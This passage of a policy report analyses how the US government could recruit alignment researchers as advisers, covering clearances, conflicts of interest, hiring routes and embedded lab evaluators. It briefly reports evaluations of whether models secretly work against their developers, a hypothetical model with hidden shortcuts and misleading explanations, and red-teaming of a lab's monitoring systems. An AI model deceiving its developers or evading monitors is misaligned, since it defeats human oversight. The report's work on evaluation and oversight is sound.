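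The court blocked the measures in March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In a separate case in September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design its model to refuse certain military tasks. Neither ruling requires the secretary to appoint anyone to a board. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

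The four-page memorandum behind the designation matters more for appointments because Emil Michael wrote it. He is the under secretary who reviews names for the Board, and his office orders JASON's support. He called Anthropic "a hostile party" and cited, among other things, that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems." The Pentagon asks its scientific advisers to question the use of technology, so an alignment researcher from any lab could read that passage and wonder how Michael would react to an unwelcome finding.

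His distrust may not be very strong, however. Two days after the memorandum's date, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Other parts of the government have been friendlier to Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. An intelligence agency that uses the model might well accept its developers on a JASON study.

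One recent case suggests caution about counting former lab employees as suitable candidates. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, but almost immediately replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. *Who is Chris Fall?*, in the Financial Express, cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. If that is right, the White House rejected him over his work there even though he had already left.

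Burns was a willing candidate with experience at two labs, and the government turned him down. His case doesn't prove that the Pentagon would reject a former Anthropic researcher as an adviser, because heading an agency is a more visible job than advising one.

### The calculation

The earlier obstacles and the experts' own willingness fit into one formula:

pool = researchers with the expertise × share who are citizens × share who can be cleared × share whose conflicts are manageable × share willing

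As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 600 researchers have the expertise, half are US citizens, 80 percent could get a clearance, 30 percent have manageable conflicts and 20 percent would agree to serve. That leaves about 14 people (600 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2). If better ethics arrangements raised the share with manageable conflicts to 80 percent, the pool would grow to about 38. Dropping the citizenship requirement instead, with the other percentages unchanged, would give about 29.

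The next table replaces the invented inputs with published data where available. The last column shows how much the central result of 20 changes when one factor is set to its low or high value and the others are held fixed.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | Basis | Pool if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with the expertise | 250 | 500 | 800 | Published counts, with adjustments | 10 to 32 |
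| Share who are citizens | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | Low value inferred from CSET's data, the others guesses | 12 to 26 |
| Share who can be cleared | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Guesses | 15 to 23 |
| Share with manageable conflicts | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Guesses | 8 to 32 |
| Share willing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Guesses | 10 to 40 |
| Resulting pool | 1 | 20 | 150 | | |

The low headcount is the sum of the September 2025 forum estimate's figures for METR, Redwood Research, three labs and the university groups. The central headcount is that estimate's worldwide total of 600 minus the British institute, the Peking University group and, as a guess, 40 more people abroad. The high headcount replaces the estimate's 85 lab employees with the 373 that Glass.ai found. All three include people who work on technical safety but couldn't judge whether retraining will fix a particular model.

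The low value for citizens, 0.3, is the share of leading AI researchers in the United States who were neither born nor educated abroad, based on CSET's figure. The share may be different for alignment researchers.

The pool would be as small as one person or as large as 150 only if every input were wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors in the five inputs are unrelated, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a range of roughly 5 to 55 people. That range is still very wide, and both the inputs and their margins of error are guesses.

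### Which factor matters most

Removing an obstacle divides the size of the pool by the share of people who now get past it, so the pool grows most when the obstacle with the smallest share is removed. In the central case, that obstacle is unwillingness to serve, and the pool would rise from 20 to 100 if everyone eligible agreed. Abolishing the citizenship rule would raise it to 40, as would resolving every conflict of interest. Granting everyone a security clearance would raise it only to 25.

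Raising the willing share from 20 to 40 percent would give 40 people, as many as abolishing the citizenship rule would, and it wouldn't require a change in the law. Shorter sessions and a lab's promise to keep paying its employees might achieve part of that increase.

This ranking depends on the guess that only a fifth of researchers would agree to serve. If 60 percent would, citizenship and conflicts of interest would be the larger obstacles. A sponsor could test the guess by asking 50 eligible researchers whether they would give up six weeks next summer. Their answers would be more useful than another count of the field, although they may overstate willingness, because saying yes to a survey is easier than filling in a clearance questionnaire.

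### Why multiplying can mislead

The formula is exact if each share is measured only among people who passed the earlier tests. For instance, the share who are willing should be measured only among citizens who could get a clearance and have manageable conflicts. Without such figures, the table uses rough averages for the whole field, which don't account for the tendency of the obstacles to affect the same people.

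Ruth's shares give her a conflict of interest that is hard to manage, and she is less willing to serve because she might have to sell them. Dana has neither problem, and nonprofits like hers may also employ a higher proportion of citizens. Splitting the 500 researchers into two groups shows the effect of these differences. All the inputs are guesses, chosen so that the averages across both groups nearly match the central case.

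| | At labs | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 200 | 300 |
| Share who are citizens | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Share who can be cleared | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share with manageable conflicts | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Share willing | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Pool | 1 | 26 |

Simply multiplying the pass rates gives 20 available advisers, but the total rises to 27 because people who pass one test are more likely to pass the next. Multiplication also doesn't show that only one of the 27 works at a lab, and that almost none of them have current experience of the largest training runs.

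The shares can also affect one another over time. For example, if a lab's researchers see officials reject a colleague, fewer of them will volunteer. The share with manageable conflicts depends on the study's question.

The formula has no term for officials who refuse to appoint someone. A ban on current Anthropic employees would remove at most one person from the total of 27, because only one of them works at a lab. A ban that also covered former employees, as the Burns case suggests it might, would reduce the total more, because people who have left a lab are the most likely to have both experience training large models and manageable conflicts of interest.

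### Comparing the pool with the need

A body that took AI seriously might want between five and 15 such members, although a single study could manage with fewer.

Recruiting five experts from a pool of 20 to 27 looks achievable. Recruiting fifteen would take more than half of the suitable people in the country, and officials have no list of who they are. JASON, the Board, the Air Force's advisers and CAISI would be recruiting from the same pool. If two of them each wanted ten members, they would use up a pool of 20. LawAI expects agencies to compete for the same people during a crisis unless they share information about whom they are calling.

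The field doubled between 2022 and 2025. If it doubled again and the proportions stayed the same, the pool of suitable people would double too. The newcomers would have less experience, but they would also have had less time to accumulate stock in AI labs.

### A large enough pool can still lack the right person

Even a pool of 20 available people may lack a specialty that a study needs. Suppose that one researcher in 20 has studied whether a model's explanations match how it reaches its verdicts, which is the specialty the missile-warning study needs. If that specialty is equally common among the people available, the chance that none of the 20 has it is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. With 27 people, it is still about 25 percent. The chance of finding nobody is much higher for a specialty that exists mainly inside the labs, such as predicting what retraining will do to a very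 large model.

Appointing another capable scientist doesn't solve this. Fall had a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience running federal research, but the Financial Express account of his career mentions no work on training or testing AI models. He resigned after about three months. In November the center still had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

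The need for trust narrows the choice further, because an official who can't follow the technical argument has to decide whether to believe the person making it. A few researchers have a record that both labs and their critics respect, perhaps because they have published findings that embarrassed a company and held up. Suppose JASON reports that retraining won't fix the warning model, and the company that built it disagrees. The sponsor might delay the system if one of those researchers signed the report, but he may well believe the company if the signatories are able people he has never heard of.

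## Ways of bringing the experts in

A sponsor that has found a suitable expert still needs a lawful way to appoint her and has to settle who pays. Federal law offers several routes, each of which avoids a different obstacle. None makes a noncitizen eligible for a clearance, and all but one leave the expert subject to section 208, the conflict-of-interest law.

### Four legal routes

Most federal agencies can appoint an outside expert or consultant under section 3109 of title 5 of the US Code. The Pentagon has long appointed outside members of its advisory committees this way. The expert can come from anywhere, including a lab, and can serve indefinitely if she works only when the agency calls. According to LawAI, the pay limit in 2025 was about $163,000 a year, or roughly $625 a day. That is about half the daily rate JASON paid in 2019. An expert can waive government pay and keep her lab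 salary.

Agencies may not use experts and consultants to do the work of regular employees or to cover staff shortages. This rule hardly affects someone who reads test results and gives an opinion, but it would affect a researcher whom the Pentagon's AI office wanted to run tests every week alongside its engineers.

Schedule A is a list of exceptions to the civil service's competitive hiring process. The exception for critical hiring needs allows 30 days of work with one 30-day extension, which is enough for a six-week study. Another lets agencies employ university faculty for up to 130 working days a year, and exchange programs with industry can last four years. Most Schedule A appointees can do the same work as regular staff but can't waive their pay. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, can add exceptions without waiting for Congress, so it could create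 one for AI specialists.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a university, nonprofit or federally funded research center can lend an employee to an agency. The two sides negotiate who pays her, and a charitable foundation can cover the lender's share. For-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, can't take part. The employee must have worked for the lender for at least 90 days, and the assignment ends automatically if she leaves the lender. Hiring usually takes three to six months.

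The remaining route is to bring experts in through a contractor, as with JASON. LawAI's interviewees estimated that an agency with a suitable contract in place can order new work within weeks, or two months at most. Setting up a new contract takes several months or more. Contractors may advise the government but may not make its decisions, and under federal guidance agencies should have staff who can judge sensitive advice for themselves. An office with nobody who understands language models would struggle to meet that standard.

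| Route | Who can come | Time and pay | What it makes easier | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or consultant | Anyone, including lab staff | No time limit for occasional work; about $625 a day at most, or unpaid | Keeping a lab salary | Section 208 |
| Schedule A | Depends on the exception; most admit lab staff | From 60 days in a year to four years in all; government pay | Hands-on work, sometimes at short notice | Section 208 |
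| IPA | Staff of universities, nonprofits and research centers | Two years, with one extension of up to two more; shared pay | Keeping a nonprofit or university salary | Section 208, and no access to lab staff |
| Contractor | Anyone the contractor engages | Set by the contract | Avoiding section 208 | Personal conflicts that nobody may be checking |

An agency can appoint someone for short periods as a special government employee (SGE). But Public Citizen argues in *Isn't That Special?* that the Trump administration has used this status to put Elon Musk and at least a dozen other people with large business interests into powerful jobs.

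The group overstates the reach of the exemption for matters affecting a whole industry, describing it as open to all SGEs when only members of federal advisory committees can use it. Its proposed reforms would not apply to those committees, but they would stop other SGEs who own, run or have a major investment in a large company from communicating with agencies that buy from it or regulate it. This would affect a lab's founder much more than a salaried researcher. It would also give the Pentagon another reason to put lab staff on the Board instead of hiring them privately as consultants.

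### A reserve cleared in advance

LawAI wants the government to recruit and clear AI specialists before it needs them. Members of its proposed national AI reserve corps would keep their normal jobs, train together regularly and serve for short periods as SGEs. Their pay and job protection would be similar to those of military reservists. The White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST could run the corps. LawAI thinks the corps is the only one of its six recommendations that might meet the government's crisis needs by itself.

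A reserve of cleared specialists mainly removes the wait for a clearance. If AI agents began to spread through a classified network, JASON or a government office could call in a reserve member that day instead of starting a clearance application that takes eight months. Regular exercises with classified material might also keep members' clearances from lapsing.

In an emergency, the corps and its reservists' employers would need the same people. Job protection would stop a company from punishing a reservist for serving, but she might still feel that her lab needed her more. Recruiting from many employers could reduce this problem, since an emergency at one lab leaves researchers at universities and nonprofits relatively free.

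Recruiting enough alignment specialists would be harder. A corps would draw on the same 20 to 27 people as JASON and the Board, so it would be wiser for all three to share one list. Section 208 would still apply to reservists, so ethics officials would need to work out in advance which emergencies each member could handle.

The Army has tried something similar on a very small scale. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives directly into the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. The Army expected each of them to serve about 120 hours a year, or 15 eight-hour days, which is half the length of JASON's summer study.

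Detachment 201 suggests that the military can make room for busy people from technology companies when it wants them. It is weaker evidence about recruiting alignment researchers, since three of the four officers were serving executives of large companies. Commissioning an expert doesn't remove a financial conflict of interest. Federal law treats a reserve officer on active duty for training as an SGE, so an officer with Palantir stock still has to stay out of matters that would affect Palantir.

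### Former lab staff and early recruits

A researcher who has left her lab and sold her shares is an obvious candidate, because she may have worked on large training runs and no longer has a financial conflict.

Her knowledge will age, though briefings from current staff could keep it fresh enough for many studies. Official distrust is harder to fix. If the White House did remove Collin Burns from CAISI because he had worked at Anthropic, selling shares wouldn't have helped him. JASON is probably safer than the Board for someone with that background, because no official has to approve each JASON member.

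An expert may also be unable to sell her shares while the lab is private, so she might leave and still have a conflict of interest for years. Labs could help by letting anyone who takes government advisory work sell at the next opportunity.

The government could instead recruit citizens before they have any stock. LawAI notes that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers often know AI systems in great detail and have no "golden handcuffs" yet. The academic calendar also leaves them time for short periods of service. Clearing 20 of them at a little over $5,000 each would cost JASON's sponsor slightly more than $100,000, or about 1.5 percent of JASON's current one-year order.

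Many of the 20 would then join labs, and the government would have paid to clear people it could no longer easily use. But a cleared researcher inside a lab can still work on general studies for JASON, and she may leave the lab later. People in this field also become useful quickly, so a student JASON invites at 26 might have a few good years as an adviser before joining a lab.

The sponsor would have to give these students real classified work to justify the clearances and keep them active. It would also need someone who can spot talent without relying on degrees and long résumés. LawAI found that independent researchers sometimes have only a bachelor's degree, and that standard government filters may miss them.

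### Asking people who stay outside

An advisory body can also get help from people who never join it. A few cleared members could remove the classified details from a problem and put it to a panel of uncleared experts, including noncitizens. However, the rewritten question could leave out a detail that matters, such as the exercise calendar.

The panel can partly protect itself by designing tests instead of guessing at causes. If the cleared members ask how to find out which inputs determine a model's verdict, the panel could tell them to change every input in turn, including dates, file names and schedules that seem unrelated to missiles. The cleared members could then discover the effect of an exercise calendar by running the tests themselves, without the panel needing to know that the calendar exists.

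This works best for simple faults. With 2,000 inputs, changing one at a time takes 2,000 runs for each test case. If the model relies on a combination of two inputs, checking every pair takes almost two million runs. Someone must then judge which pairs deserve attention, which is difficult without seeing the system. The results may also be secret, since they show how to fool the system. An uncleared panel can therefore help plan a study but will often be unable to interpret the results. If the Pentagon itself convened the panel to give collective advice, the panel might also need a charter under the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

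Current lab staff can brief a body without joining it. Someone who gives an unclassified talk on retraining spends an afternoon on it instead of a summer. She needs no clearance and doesn't become a federal employee, so section 208 doesn't apply to her.

A lab that sends a speaker can choose one who will make the company look good, and can decide what she may reveal. JASON could ask two rival labs the same written questions and hear their answers separately. If one says that retraining usually removes a hidden shortcut and the other says that the shortcut tends to return, JASON would know which claim to investigate and could ask both labs for test records. This wouldn't uncover a failure that neither lab wants to discuss, so the members still need enough expertise to notice when an answer is incomplete.

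### Evaluators inside the labs

Independent evaluators who work inside the labs could become advisers with current knowledge and no stock in the companies. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let such evaluators work inside his company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Later that month the two companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

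Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It then announced on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may object publicly to a redaction.

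OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. The team will see training checkpoints, some training data and the records of OpenAI's monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of groups but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

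These evaluators will learn things that outsiders normally can't. For example, METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The evaluators also shouldn't have lab stock. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists holding no equity in the company under review as part of independence. They will watch models in training but won't have the experience of running the training themselves.

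Their other ties to the labs vary. METR accepts free use of the labs' models but no payment for assessing risks. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has objected to such commercial ties in an open letter. JASON would have good reason to prefer a METR evaluator to one from Accenture, at least for a study of Anthropic's models.

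Confidentiality is the bigger obstacle. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team at Anthropic works under binding agreements, and that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An evaluator who later joined JASON would presumably need the lab's permission to describe much of what she had seen. The labs could settle this in advance with a clause that lets former evaluators answer questions from cleared advisory bodies.

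Lab employees may also hesitate to speak openly. OpenAI fired three people in the autumn of 2026, and two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, researchers who saw colleagues fired may be careful about what they tell evaluators informally.

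The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have only 12 members between them. If the guesses used earlier for people outside the labs apply, about 9 percent of them, or one person, would be a citizen who could get a clearance, has manageable conflicts and would agree to serve. If Apollo's arrangement continued with six new people every four months, 36 would pass through in two years, and about three would be available. Most of these people probably belong to the existing pool already, so embedding would improve what its members know without adding many new ones. That would still be valuable, because almost nobody in the pool has current knowledge from inside a lab.

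### How Britain does it

Britain's AI Security Institute hires lab researchers as civil servants instead of inviting them onto a part-time committee. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming its chief scientist. The institute has advertised senior technical jobs at around £145,000 a year, which is well below lab pay but high for the British civil service.

The institute matches its vetting to the post. In its advertisements, it has required everyone to pass a basic check of identity, employment and criminal record, preferred people who could pass a further counter-terrorism check, and asked for higher clearance only where the work needs it. A new researcher can therefore begin testing models without the equivalent of a Top Secret investigation. British vetting also puts much weight on how long someone has lived in the country, so foreign nationals can sometimes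 get clearances that the United States would refuse them.

Hiring experts full-time removes the conflict of interest that comes from keeping a lab job, but any lab shares they own still create one. When the investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the institute's forerunner in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build large AI models. A researcher with a large amount of unvested stock would have to give up more than he did.

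The Pentagon couldn't copy this for JASON, because its members keep their academic jobs and most need high clearances. CAISI could copy more of it, since much of CAISI's work is on models that anyone can download. Experienced CAISI staff could then apply for clearances and move on to classified studies.

### Three candidates

How to bring an expert in depends heavily on the person, as three hypothetical researchers show. Ben was born in Ohio and works at a privately owned lab, where he has $600,000 in unvested RSUs and no other shares. Mei is a naturalized US citizen who was born in Chengdu and tests models at a nonprofit. Her parents still live in China. Claire is a Canadian permanent resident who left a lab for a university in February 2026 and sold all her stock.

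| | Ben | Mei | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or consultant | Open, but section 208 limits his work | Open | Could not be cleared |
| Schedule A | Open, with the same limits | Open | Perhaps a job, but no clearance |
| IPA | Closed, because his lab is a for-profit company | Open if her nonprofit qualifies | Her university qualifies, but she could not be cleared |
| JASON, through its contractor | Open | Open | Could not be cleared |
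| Clearance | Probably routine | Uncertain | Not before citizenship |
| Best use now | General studies at JASON | Uncleared panel while she waits | Uncleared panel |

JASON suits Ben better than the Board, where his RSUs would cause the same problems as Ruth's. He could study why models give false explanations there, and JASON could exclude him from findings about any lab's product. Waiting for his RSUs to vest before joining the Board might not help, because labs often grant new ones every year.

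Mei, by contrast, would have more trouble with her clearance than with her finances. She has no stock, and an IPA assignment would let her nonprofit keep paying her while she worked for an agency. But her parents live in Chengdu, and an adjudicator will worry about that whether she joins as a consultant or a contractor, because every route uses the same adjudicative guidelines. Her sponsor should apply early, plan for a long investigation and not count on an interim clearance. Any special conditions on her clearance could also limit her usefulness at JASON, which works for several agencies.

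Claire is the easiest to hire, and Schedule A even has an exception for employing noncitizens when no qualified citizen is available. But she is the hardest to use, because the job would not give her access to Top Secret material. In rare cases, a limited access authorization might let her join one Secret study.

If she got her green card in 2024, she could apply for citizenship in 2029 and might be ready for JASON in the summer of 2030 or 2031. By then her lab experience would be more than four years old. Embedded evaluation doesn't normally require a security clearance, so she could spend part of the wait inside a lab to keep her knowledge current.
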